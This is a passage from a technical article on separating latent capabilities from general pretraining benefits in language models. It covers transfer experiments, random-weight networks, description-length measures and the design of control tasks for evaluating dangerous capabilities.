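When a network had been trained on copying, transferring only its attention layers worked 80 percentage points better than transferring the whole network. Copying and recall both require going back to the right earlier token, so it makes sense that the attention layers were useful. Shinnick and colleagues suggest that the MLP layers had learned something specific to copying that interfered with the new task.

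The whole network trained on copying did little better at recall than a network with random weights, even though its attention layers held almost everything needed for fast learning. Small savings in a test for latent capabilities therefore do not rule out a useful component, because other layers can mask it.

Nested brackets of four types gave the opposite result. The whole network transferred very well, but neither the attention layers nor the MLP layers helped by themselves. The two kinds of layer may depend on each other here, or part of the benefit may come from other parts of the network. According to Shinnick and colleagues, transferring the whole network also carried over the position embeddings, the numbers that encode where each token stands, if the earlier sequences were long enough. The bracket strings had 128 tokens, more than the roughly 61 in a recall problem, while the copying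 sequences had fewer than a recall problem. The learned position embeddings may therefore have contributed to the 98.3%.

Transferring only the MLP layers never clearly helped these tiny networks. On recall, reversed addition and sorting, it gave lower average accuracy than starting from random weights, for every type of procedural data. On ordinary addition, it gained at most 6 points, well within the variation between runs. But transferring attention layers trained to remove repeats raised accuracy from 59.1% to 81.1% on addition and from 82.7% to 98.1% on sorting.

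Jiang and colleagues also combined attention layers trained on removing repeats with MLP layers trained on Rule 110. The combined network beat random weights on all four tasks, with 94.4% on recall, 80.3% on addition, 82.9% on reversed addition and 99.4% on sorting. They take this as evidence that useful parts can be combined. Most of the improvement over the attention layers alone was on reversed addition, where those layers had lowered accuracy to 54.4%, from an average of 76.4% with random weights. The random-weight runs varied widely, so the MLP layers may have done little more than undo that drop.

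### Code, language and the two kinds of layer

The pattern changed in models with 124 million weights. Jiang and colleagues again got the best results on Java code without comments by moving only the attention layers, but moving only the MLP layers worked best for Wikipedia articles and web text. Moving everything worked best for data that mixes ordinary language with formal structure, such as commented code and mathematics problems. On web text, moving only the MLP layers reduced the share of text needed to reach the same loss from 55% to 42%, which raised savings from 45% to 58%.

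The result for language is surprising because researchers usually associate MLP layers with stored facts, and sorted lists contain no facts about the world. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, provide some evidence for that association. They trained small transformers to memorise about 262,000 arbitrary pairings of numbers. A transformer memorised all of them when every weight was trainable, but only 19% when its MLP layers were frozen at random values. Freezing those layers halves the number of trainable weights, but that doesn't explain the whole drop, because the amount stored per trainable weight also fell, from 3.0 bits to 1.1. Jiang and colleagues cannot yet explain how procedural data prepares MLP layers for language.

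Lee and colleagues ran the reverse experiment. They trained a model on cellular automata, reset one kind of layer to random weights, and then trained the model on web text or code. Resetting the attention layers hurt results most on both. Resetting the MLP and layer norm weights improved results on web text and made almost no difference on code. Lee and colleagues conclude that attention layers learn general ways of tracking dependencies, while MLP layers store patterns that help only if the new data resembles the old.

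The two groups thus disagree about language, perhaps partly because their experiments measure different things. Copying one kind of layer into a new network tests whether that kind is enough by itself, while resetting it tests whether the other layers can do without it. The artificial data also differed. Sorting always follows the same rule, but a network has to infer a new rule for each automaton sequence, and only attention can bring together the information needed to infer it. Also, if the attention layers had mainly adapted to the scale of the oversized token embeddings that Stern and colleagues identified, resetting them would hurt performance even if they contained no reusable computation.

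Lee and colleagues therefore also looked for a specific computation, the searching step of an induction head. They gave models with 1.6 billion weights a random sequence of automaton tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how strongly each attention head attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. From each score they subtracted the same head's score on a sequence that did not repeat, so that a head would not score higher just because it always attends a fixed distance back. They counted a head if it scored higher than 99% of the heads in untrained models.

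Models trained on automata had 22 times as many such heads as untrained models. By definition, 1% of untrained heads pass the test, so roughly 22% of the trained heads did, or about 170 of the 768 in each model. The automaton stage had clearly built something that a model also needs for text. But the test measures only which positions a head attends to, not whether it then copies the right token, and Lee and colleagues ran it before the models had been trained on any text. An ordinary model also forms induction heads, so the automaton stage may only save the time needed to form them.

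In another test, they replaced each word of a text with an automaton token, using the same token whenever a word recurred, and gave the result to a model trained only on automata. Early in automaton training, the model's predictions on these disguised texts improved somewhat. Nothing in its training linked the tokens to words, so a likely reason is that it had learned to use repetition within a passage. Later in training, its performance on the two kinds of data diverged, which fits the repeated finding that the benefit of artificial data can peak and then decline.

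### What untrained networks can already do

Random weights have served as the baseline so far, which assumes that a network contains nothing useful before training. Zhong and Andreas (2024) tested this assumption in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They gave transformers random weights, froze all the attention and MLP layers, and trained only the embeddings and the output layer, so the networks could learn only how to encode their inputs and read off their outputs. The table compares the median accuracy of these networks over ten runs, in percent, with that of fully trained ones. Width is the number of values the network stores for each token.

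| Task | Frozen, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Frozen, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and taking the remainder after dividing by 199 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 97.2 |
| Recall | 100.0 | 100.0 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Adding ten-digit numbers, digits reversed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 26.6 | 67.5 |
| Judging whether brackets balance | 100.0 | 92.3 | 87.3 | 100.0 |

The wide frozen networks solved every task. On recall, one showed the attention pattern of an induction head, although its attention layers were untrained. Zhong and Andreas explain this by *subspace selection*. A wide random layer transforms its input in many ways at once, and the trained embeddings map the input into a few directions in which the layer happens to do something useful. A narrow layer has far fewer directions available.

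Zhong and Andreas conclude that some algorithmic capabilities are present before training. This description is generous, because the trained embeddings perform much of the computation. In the remainder task, for example, the embeddings arrange the numbers in a circle, which turns addition into rotation. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the output layer, accuracy was 17.7% on recall and 0.4% on new remainder problems.

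The frozen networks were also much weaker at tasks that require storing a lot of information. They memorised 4.5% of a large set of arbitrary associations, while fully trained networks memorised 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a frozen network of width 512 wrote mostly grammatical sentences that made little sense, and its loss was about the same as that of a fully trained network of width 32.

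Dong and colleagues froze less of the network. In one version, they froze only the weights that compute queries and keys and trained the rest. This model still formed induction heads and reached 97.0% accuracy on recall, compared with 100% for an ordinary transformer. Its perplexity on educational web text was about 24, compared with 21 for the ordinary transformer. In another version, each token drew on earlier ones in fixed random proportions, whatever the tokens were. Recall accuracy fell to 11.2% and perplexity rose to about 59, although the model could still add ten-digit numbers and judge whether brackets were balanced. Recall therefore needs attention that responds to the content of the sequence, but the network doesn't have to learn its queries and keys. A transformer's design makes induction heads easy to form, so finding them in a model is weak evidence about what it was trained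 on.

The networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on recall had a width of 16 and reached 11.3% accuracy from random weights, almost the same as the 12.0% that Zhong and Andreas found for fully trained networks of that width. A network with a width of 1,024 can learn recall perfectly while its inner layers keep their random weights. The jump from 11.3% to 98.3% after bracket training therefore shows how much a ready-made computation helps a network that is too small to find one easily. A large model would probably find one without bracket training, so the savings would be smaller.

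A network trained from scratch also contains random computations, so they lower the number of examples needed on both sides of the comparison, and their presence doesn't show that they account for the savings. They are a problem when a researcher trains a small part of a model and credits the frozen remainder with the capability. For the bracket task, the trained embeddings and output layer make up less than 1% of the wide network's weights, so the same reasoning would imply that a random network could already balance brackets.

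### Parts of a capability

Bracket tracking is more than an optimisation effect because it performs part of the computation that the new task requires. Removing the attention heads that track brackets makes the trained language model worse, whereas a better learning rate helps a network reach a solution but isn't part of that solution. Yet a model that can track brackets may still be far from the target capability. To solve max(4, 3, min(2, 3)), for example, a network must work out which numbers belong to which operation, find the smaller of 2 and 3, pass the result outwards, and find the largest of 4, 3 and 2. Training on brackets could supply the grouping and make the other steps easier to learn, but the network would still need to learn the meaning of "min".

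In the recall experiments, even networks given nearly ideal attention layers trained on 10 million recall examples before reaching 99%. If the whole capability had already been present, the networks would only have needed to learn when to use it, which should take very few examples. Whether a shared part counts as a capability depends on the definition, but it is not the capability the evaluator was testing for.

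Stronger evidence would come from finding the steps of the task inside the model before any fine-tuning. For the nested problem, the model's internal signals should represent 2 after it has read the inner bracket and 4 by the end, and they should represent the corresponding values on problems it has never seen. Researchers can check this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a given value from these signals. They would also have to run the same probe on a network with random weights, because Zhong and Andreas showed how much a trained input or output layer can achieve using random computations.

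Even if a probe succeeds, the model may not use the value. To test whether it does, researchers can replace the internal signal for the inner result with the signal from a problem whose inner result is 9. This should change the model's final internal value from 4 to 9 if the model is carrying out the procedure, but not if it only tracks brackets.

A further check would reverse the pruning experiment of Hu and colleagues. Researchers would fine-tune the model, find the heads and MLP layers that now produce the correct answers, and examine the same components in the original model. If those components already computed the same intermediate results, fine-tuning mostly connected an existing procedure to the output. If they computed only the grouping, the model learned the rest during fine-tuning, even if it learned quickly.

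These tests work best for tasks whose steps are known in advance. Nobody has a comparable list of steps for finding a flaw in a large program or planning an experiment, and a model may solve such a task in a way researchers did not think to look for. A failed search is therefore much weaker evidence than a successful one. Evaluators will have to rely largely on how the model learns and behaves for most of the capabilities that worry them.

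## How a better prior speeds learning of a task the model cannot yet do

Pretraining can give a network part of the computation that a new task requires, such as an attention head that looks up earlier tokens. It can also help when the network cannot yet do any of the task's steps, by changing which rules the network favours. Learning theorists call such preferences inductive bias and describe them with a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible rule before the learner sees any examples. A learner needs fewer examples when its prior gives more probability to the correct rule.

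### The Occam bound

A standard result, the *Occam bound*, turns this into a number of examples. Suppose a learner finds all the rules that fit its n training examples perfectly and picks the one with the highest prior probability. With probability at least 1 − d, its error rate on new examples is then limited as follows:

error ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / n

P(h) is the prior probability of the correct rule, and d is the risk the learner accepts of drawing a misleading set of examples.

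A rule with an error rate above ε fits n random examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). If P is the rule's prior probability, setting e^(−εn) equal to P × d gives the rule an error limit of ε = (ln(1/P) + ln(1/d)) / n. The chance that any rule above its limit fits all the examples is at most the sum of P × d over all rules, which is at most d because prior probabilities add up to no more than 1. The rule the learner picks has at least as high a prior probability as the correct one, so its limit is at least as low.

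The table shows how many examples are enough under four hypothetical priors when the error rate is 5% and d is 1%, with savings relative to the first row.

| Prior probability of the correct rule | Possible interpretation | Examples | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^−100 | One of 2^100 equally likely rules | 1,478 | – |
| 2^−40 | A moderately good general prior | 647 | 56% |
| 2^−5 | A simple rule, given a general preference for simplicity | 161 | 89% |
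| 2^−3 | One of eight procedures stored in the model | 134 | 91% |

Of the learners in the last two rows, one already contains the procedure and only has to select it, while the other has never carried out the task and merely favours simple rules, of which this is one. An evaluator who measured savings of 89% and 91% could not tell them apart. In every row, 92 of the examples serve only to reduce the risk of failure to 1%. Without them, savings would be 95% and 97%, and the learners would be no easier to distinguish.

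The bound gives a number of examples that is always enough, but a learner may need far fewer, so these figures do not predict a learning curve. For example, if each yes-or-no label rules out half of the remaining candidates, about 100 examples can single out one rule among 2^100.

A real network may also need more than the bound suggests, because the bound assumes that the learner can find the rule it prefers. Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, designed a training objective that favours simple solutions. On an algorithmic task, the objective favoured a solution that worked well on new examples, but standard optimisers failed to find it from random weights. Pretraining can therefore help by making a good rule easier to find, even if it does not change how strongly the network prefers that rule.

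### Learning a prior from many tasks

Experts used to build inductive bias into a learner by hand, for example by choosing which features of an image it could use. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) works out when a learner can instead acquire a bias from experience. The learner samples tasks from an "environment" of related tasks and looks for a set of rules that contains a good solution to each of them. It then considers only that set on a new task from the same environment. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes this as learning with a prior over priors.

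For features computed by a neural network, Baxter showed that the number of examples needed per task grows no faster than

a + b/t

up to a constant factor. Here t is the number of tasks, a is the number of examples a task would need if the learner already had the right features, and b measures how many different sets of features it has to choose from. With made-up values of a = 50 and b = 10,000, a single task needs 10,050 examples. With 100 tasks, each needs 150, and with 10,000 tasks each needs 51. The cost of finding good features is shared, until only the cost of the task itself remains. The number of tasks needed before the features reliably help with new ones grows in proportion to b.

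In an earlier experiment that Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters, then used that measure unchanged to learn 2,600 characters it had not seen. The program had no latent ability to recognise the new characters, since it had no information about them, but its measure reflected which differences between characters matter.

Baxter's guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment, and a learner that trains on a single task is likely to acquire a bias specific to that task. The environment of a modern language model may be very wide, because its pretraining data contains so many kinds of text that most fine-tuning tasks probably resemble something in it.

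### Priors from random computation

Some researchers have tried to give networks, through training, a prior that suits almost any task. Their ideal is *Solomonoff induction*, a theoretical method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program of length L bits a prior probability of 2^−L, so shorter programs start out more probable, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Universal Predictors* that if the shortest program that generates an endless stream of data is N bits long, the method makes fewer than N errors before it predicts the rest perfectly.

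No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, so Grau-Moya and colleagues approximated it by training networks to predict the output of random programs with limited length and running time. In theory, a network that fully minimises its loss on such data predicts like a Bayesian learner whose prior is the distribution of programs. Large transformers trained this way also did well on other kinds of sequence. However, according to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), they often did worse than all the other networks tested on sequences longer than those in training, possibly because of how they encoded positions.

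*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested the idea on real text and code. The training data came from LSTMs with random weights. Each LSTM turned random characters into a sequence with some structure, and its output could become the input of a later LSTM, so structure built up over several rounds. A transformer then trained on about 20 million of these sequences, each 512 characters long. Different LSTMs produce different characters most often, so memorising which characters are frequent for one LSTM is useless for the next. The transformer gains more from learning patterns that hold across all of them, such as that a character frequent early in a sequence tends to stay frequent.

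Bloem first tested the transformer without any further training, on data that included Wikipedia, a German book, a JavaScript library and the Linux source code. The transformer predicted these data substantially better than a Markov model that predicts each character from at most five preceding ones, using statistics from the same passage. Larger transformers did better than smaller ones. The transformer had never trained on English, but it could pick up some of the regularities of a passage while processing it.

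Bloem then fine-tuned one of the transformers on Wikipedia and on Linux code. On both, it reached roughly its final performance about a million training sequences sooner than the same network starting from random weights. Bloem used the highest learning rate at which the network with random weights was stable, so the learning rate was not chosen to favour pretraining. But the experiment did not control for weight scale or for pretraining on patternless data, so part of the speedup may have come from easier optimisation. The test without further training is better evidence for a learned prior, because the weights did not change during it.

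A prior can't help with everything, because all learners do equally well when averaged over every conceivable task (the *no-free-lunch theorem*). Bloem replies that real data come from processes a computer could imitate, so a learner can do better on all such data by doing worse on data that no such process would produce. Bloem's transformer fell well short of this. It did not beat the Markov model on most of the artificial test data and failed to solve some very simple tasks, including one where six random bits are followed by the same bits reversed.

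*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) offers a possible reason for such uneven results. It studies networks that learn within a sequence while their weights stay fixed. An ideal Bayesian learner's total prediction error on a task is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the task's prior probability. If a network's total loss over a sequence is η bits worse than the ideal, averaged over all training tasks, this shortfall can add an error proportional to η/w on a single task. With η = 0.1, η/w is 0.8 for a task with a probability of 1 in 8, but 102 for one with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The added error is only of order η when averaged over tasks in proportion to their probabilities.

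General savings may therefore be large on tasks that resemble common pretraining data and small or absent on unusual ones. An evaluator who estimated these savings from a very unusual task could subtract too little.

### How many bits the training data supply

The prior also determines how much information a learner has to take from its examples. One way to measure this is *prequential coding*, which Blier and Ollivier (2018) explain in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a set of labelled pictures, and Bob has the same pictures without the labels. Both start with the same untrained network. Alice sends the first few labels in a simple code, and both train their networks on them. She then encodes the next few labels using the network's predictions, both train again, and they repeat this for the remaining labels. A label to which the network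 gives probability p takes −log2(p) bits to encode, so the messages get shorter as the network improves. Bob ends up with the same trained network as Alice without receiving any weights.

Sending the labels for the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST takes 199,000 bits without a network, while prequential coding took 4,100 bits. Sending the weights of a million-weight network directly, at 32 bits each, would take 32 million bits.

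The excess description length (EDL) of Donoway and colleagues is this total minus what the finished model would still need:

EDL = (sum of the losses on each example before training on it) − n × (final loss on new examples)

Suppose a model is trained on five questions with four possible answers each. Encoding the correct answers takes 2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, and with the finished model it takes 0.1 bits per new question. The sum for the five questions is 4.3 bits, so EDL is 4.3 − 5 × 0.1 = 3.8 bits.

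For an ideal Bayesian learner, the prior sets an upper bound on EDL. The learner averages the predictions of all rules, weighted by their probabilities, so if the correct rule h has prior probability P(h), the learner gives the correct labels at least P(h) times the probability that h gives them. If h predicts every label with certainty, encoding all the labels takes at most log2(1/P(h)) bits. This bound is 3 bits for a rule stored among eight and 5 bits for the simple rule in the earlier table. Measuring in bits therefore has the same problem as measuring in examples.

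Real networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, and a network's EDL can depend on the training method. If a network has no working procedure for a task, its loss may stay high while it builds one, even if a few examples would be enough in principle to identify the rule. EDL could therefore be higher for a task the model cannot yet do, even if its prior favours it, than for one it can already do. Experiments are needed to measure the difference.

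Donoway and colleagues use simplified models of learning to explain what EDL measures. In the first, the labels are random. With four equally likely labels, each one takes 2 bits to encode before training and a new one still takes 2 bits afterwards, so EDL is zero on average, however long the training. If a network memorises the random labels and becomes confidently wrong about new ones, EDL is negative. They also shuffled the labels in a test on language models, and EDL fell to nearly zero. This confirms that EDL measures learnable structure and not the amount of training. It doesn't show why a model learns quickly, because shuffled labels leave no rule that a stored capability or a general prior could help the model learn.

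Their second model, *hypothesis collapse*, generalizes the earlier example in which 3 bits were enough to choose among eight stored procedures. A single yes-or-no answer can settle the choice if it is surprising. If seven of eight equally likely rules predict "no" and the answer is "yes", the learner had given "yes" a probability of 1/8, so the answer carries 3 bits of information.

The calculation depends only on the probabilities of the eight rules, so the result is the same whether the learner has a working procedure for each rule or just prefers these eight to all others.

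Another model concerns *format learning*. Suppose every response has to begin with "The answer is". The language model learns these words within a few examples, after which they supply no more information. EDL per example may therefore fall at first, then rise when the model starts to learn the task itself. An evaluator who stops too early sees only the fall, which Donoway and colleagues also expect from elicitation. Scoring only the answer, without the opening words, reduces this risk.

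### The signatures of elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows in elicitation, but to rise first in teaching. They illustrate the rise with a task made up of many separate pieces of knowledge. If there are 50 pieces and each example covers one at random, the model needs about 225 examples on average to see them all. Its performance on new examples improves mainly as it approaches full coverage, and further examples add little.

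*Bits That Count* reports these patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion weights, and in TinyStories-1B. The tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The paper concludes from controlled experiments that the patterns depend on whether the model has prior knowledge relevant to the task.

Relevant prior knowledge could still mean a well-matched prior. Consider a task whose input is a row of 100 zeros and ones. The label says whether a secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones. In fact the set contains only position 37, so the label just copies that digit. Two ideal Bayesian learners try to work this out:

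- The first considers all 2^100 sets equally likely. Its predictions on new inputs stay at chance until it has seen about 100 examples, then become perfect. EDL per example is close to zero, jumps to nearly 1 bit and then falls, which is the pattern of teaching.
- The second strongly favours sets with a single position. It has about 100 candidates, and each label rules out half of them, so about seven examples are enough. Its total EDL is under 7 bits, and EDL per example falls from then on, which is the pattern of elicitation.

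The learners differ only in how strongly their priors favor small sets. The second had no information about position 37 before training, but in an experiment whose smallest training set had ten examples, it would appear to have been able to do the task already.

Donoway and colleagues taught a model multiplication beforehand, and their experiment shows that relevant training can change the pattern. It doesn't show that the training has to be relevant. Testing that would require a second model with an equal amount of training on something else, such as sorting. If sorting also greatly reduced the information the model needed, much of the effect would be general.

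TinyStories-1B might be close to the missing control. If it was trained on little besides simple stories, as its name suggests, it would have had general language training but hardly any arithmetic. If fine-tuning it on arithmetic then produced the pattern of teaching, that would show that this much general training is not enough to produce the pattern of elicitation. But modern models are trained on far more varied data, which probably gives them a much better general prior.

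Counting trained weights instead of bits leads to a similar problem. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training up to 100 weights recovered as much as half of the gain from fine-tuning, but recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 1,600 bits, too few to store a complicated procedure. Nearly everything the improved model does must therefore depend on the frozen weights.

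But the frozen weights may contain general computations that fine-tuning recombines, and some of the recovered gain may come from learning the format of the answers. An evaluator also can't tell from the number of trained weights how many examples it took to find good values for them. To interpret the figures, the evaluator would need to know how much of the gain 100 weights can recover on a task the model cannot already know.

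### The length of a program that uses the model

In February 2026, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure that covers examples, weights and prompts alike. The *complexity* of a task at a given score is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. The program may have free access to a model's weights, in which case the complexity is conditional on that model. The information the model contains about the task is the difference:

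information = complexity without the model − complexity with the model

Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program exactly, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program. The first contains a compressed prompt, the second contains compressed training examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them, and the third contains the values of a small set of added weights. Prompts gave the best results for very short programs, training examples for medium lengths, and added weights for the longest.

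Some of the programs were very short. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pretrained models began with accuracies between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the accuracy of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised the English-to-French translation score of a smaller model, Olmo3-7B, from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations.

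Reaching the best possible score took much more. The table shows roughly how long a program had to be before further length stopped helping.

| Model | Test | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | GSM8K | 0.6 megabytes |
| Olmo3-7B, pretrained | Instruction following | 3 megabytes |
| SmolLM3, pretrained | GSM8K | 6 gigabytes |
| Both models after post-training | Both tests | About 1 kilobyte |

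Post-training is the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible, though reaching it often takes a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and that after post-training less than a kilobyte is enough. No program they tried got Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K when its weights were random, while the best result after pretraining was 67.6%.

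The post-training data of both models included the training examples for both tests, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could partly explain why the programs became so short. A model that has just practised a kind of problem needs little further instruction in it, whether the practice revived an old ability or created a new one. The short programs are therefore not clear evidence that post-training elicited what pretraining had taught.

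General language skill also improves a model's results under this method. The programs store their prompts and training examples compressed with the model's own predictions. A model that predicts English better compresses English examples more, so its programs are shorter for every task with English examples, including tasks at which it has no special ability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that their measure could help assess the risk of releasing a model's weights. If the weights contain little information about a dangerous task, releasing them does not make the task easier. That information is the task's complexity without any model minus its complexity given the model, and they could not measure the first term. Even an exact figure would include more than the dangerous capability. For example, a program that solves a mathematics problem without a model would have to include a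 command of English, and the formula would count that as information about mathematics. A better first term would be the task's complexity given a reference learner, a model with comparable training but no exposure to the task.

### When few bits are strong evidence

If a model needs only a few bits to learn a task, the task has a short description given that model and the training method. Either a stored capability or a general prior that happens to match the task can make the description short. Which of these is more likely depends largely on how complicated the task is.

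Prior probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 32 rules can have a probability of 2^−5 or higher, while about a trillion can have a probability of 2^−40. For any given kind of input and set of instructions, a general preference for simplicity can therefore raise only a handful of rules to 2^−5. Reversing a list is probably one of them. Writing correct programs in an obscure language with thousands of arbitrary conventions is not, because no general preference favours those conventions over others. Learning to reverse a list from a few bits would therefore show very little about what the model already knew, whereas learning the obscure language from a few bits would mean that most of its conventions must already have been in the weights.

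The argument is weaker if the task shares most of its content with many others. A task in ordinary English that looks very complicated when learned from scratch may add only a simple rule to what any language model has already learned. The argument depends on how many bits the task adds to that shared content, which neither savings nor EDL measures directly.

Counting bits also leaves out computation. A few hundred bits are enough to describe the rules of noughts and crosses, and a network with random weights can learn to play perfectly by playing against itself. The ability comes from many steps of computation during training, with very little outside information, rather than from the random weights. Task complexity also leaves out computation, because it places no limit on how long a program may run. An evaluator should therefore record training steps alongside bits. A model that performs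 well after a few bits and a few steps had much less opportunity to build the procedure during fine-tuning.

It also helps to check which rule the model has learned. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a choice of the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = length of the rule + N × extra bits per example caused by its errors

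Suppose a shortcut takes 20 bits to describe plus 0.5 extra bits per training example, while the intended rule takes 100 bits plus 0.1 extra bits per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total until there are 200 examples, after which the intended rule needs fewer. Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify pictures of digits as smaller or larger than 5. A digit's colour was an easy but unreliable clue, while its shape was reliable but harder to use. As the amount of data changed, the networks switched between clues in the order that the total bit counts predicted.

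The length of a rule depends on what the learner already contains. If pretraining shortened the intended rule from 100 bits to 10, that rule would have an advantage from the first example. An evaluator could therefore fine-tune a model on a few examples that fit both the intended rule and a shortcut, then test it on examples where the two disagree. A model with only a simple preference for short rules should favour the shortcut, while one that already stores the capability should favour the intended rule. But choosing the intended rule would not prove that the capability was stored. A network that had learned to recognise shapes in general would also use the shape of a digit more easily, even if it had never compared a number with 5.

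## Comparisons that separate general from specific savings

Almost any useful pretraining can make a model learn faster than it would from random weights, so faster learning than from scratch is weak evidence of a latent capability. An evaluator needs a comparison in which the general benefits of pretraining appear on both sides and cancel out. The comparison can use a second pretrained model or a second task.

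### Splitting a factor of five

Suppose a network needs 100,000 examples to learn a dangerous task from scratch, while the model under test needs 20,000. Savings are 80%, a factor of 5. The evaluator then fine-tunes a reference learner, which has had comparable pretraining but no exposure to the capability, and finds that it needs 40,000 examples. The factor of 5 now splits in two:

100,000 / 20,000 = (100,000 / 40,000) × (40,000 / 20,000)

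5 = 2.5 × 2

General savings account for the 2.5 and specific savings for the 2.

The evaluator could instead keep the model and change the task. A *control task* matches the target in form and difficulty, but the model cannot have learned it already. Suppose the control task also takes 100,000 examples from scratch, and the tested model learns it from 40,000. The general factor is again 2.5, and dividing 5 by 2.5 leaves 2.

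Dividing speedup factors is safer than subtracting percentages. Here total savings are 80% and general savings are 60%, and the difference of 20 percentage points corresponds to a factor of 2. The same difference between 99% and 79% would correspond to a factor of 21.

Using a reference learner assumes that the two models would learn equally fast if neither had the capability. If the reference learner is weaker in general, it understates general savings. For example, a reference learner as good as the tested model might have needed only 25,000 examples, in which case the general factor is 4 and the specific factor is 1.25, so the evaluator's estimate of 2 for the specific factor is too high. If the reference learner has some of the capability, the evaluator understates the specific factor, which can hide a real capability. The specific factor, 40,000 / 20,000, doesn't depend on training from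 scratch, so badly scaled random weights can't distort it, though both pretrained models still need fair tuning.

Using a control task assumes that pretraining would speed up both tasks equally in a model without the capability. This assumption can fail badly. In the small networks of Jiang and colleagues, one kind of bracket training made recall much better but addition worse. Two tasks that are equally hard to learn from scratch may still be a poor match, because one may resemble the pretraining data much more than the other. If the model already partly knows the control task, general savings will look too large. Using several control tasks helps because it reveals how much general savings vary. If the tested model learns ten control tasks between 1.5 and 7 times faster, with an average of 2.5, then learning the target task 5 times faster is unremarkable.

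The two designs also work together. In this example, the evaluator has measured the reference learner on the control task as well:

| Examples needed | Target task | Control task |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Reference learner | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Tested model | 20,000 | 40,000 |

Either design alone gives a specific factor of 2. But the tested model learns both tasks twice as fast as the reference learner, so it may just be a better learner, and the target task is easier than the control task for both models. Dividing the tested model's advantage on the target by its advantage on the control gives 2 / 2 = 1, which means there are no specific savings. If the reference learner had needed 40,000 examples for the control task, the same number as the tested model, the factor of 2 would have remained.

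### Building a control task

Control tasks come from research on probes, which read information from a network's internal signals. A probe may succeed because the information is there or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labeled each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. They called the difference in accuracy between the two tasks *selectivity*.

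| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one can learn almost any assignment of tags, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also changed which layer of ELMo looked better. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4).

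But random tags would be a poor control for learning speed, because a probe has to memorise them word by word, whereas parts of speech follow patterns. Hewitt and Liang found that giving the probes fewer training sentences increased selectivity, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn. Even a model with no special ability would therefore learn the real task faster than the control, and an evaluator would mistake the difference for specific savings.

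A better control task has its own rules to learn. For example, to test whether a model knows an obscure programming language, an evaluator could invent a second language by randomly reassigning the first one's arbitrary conventions. The two languages would be about equally hard to learn from scratch, but only the real one could have been in the pretraining data. The real language would still be easier to learn wherever its conventions make sense to someone who knows English, as with a command called "print".

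Pretrained weights can help even with random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a pretrained model given the task through a prompt reached 74.48% accuracy on randomly assigned tags, 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. This complicates probing studies but is useful to evaluators of savings, who want to know how much the weights help with material they cannot contain.

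Controls can also target a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct direct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only a state's position. Two controls address this. One gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position can't help tell them apart. All 50 probes at the layers of main interest beat this second control. For savings, the equivalent would be a control task with the same answer format, length and vocabulary as the target task, so that learning the format quickly helps equally with both.

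Psychologists dealt with the same confound earlier, in verbal-learning experiments. People who have just memorised one list of word pairs tend to learn the next list faster, even if the lists have no words in common. Part of this *nonspecific transfer* is a short-lived warm-up, and part is lasting skill at memorising lists. To separate it from the effect of the words themselves, experimenters had one group learn a related first list and a control group learn an unrelated first list of similar difficulty, then had both groups learn the same second list. Like a reference learner, the control group had the practice without the relevant content. Experimenters measured nonspecific transfer by comparing the control group with people who had learned no first list.

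### Models retrained without the data

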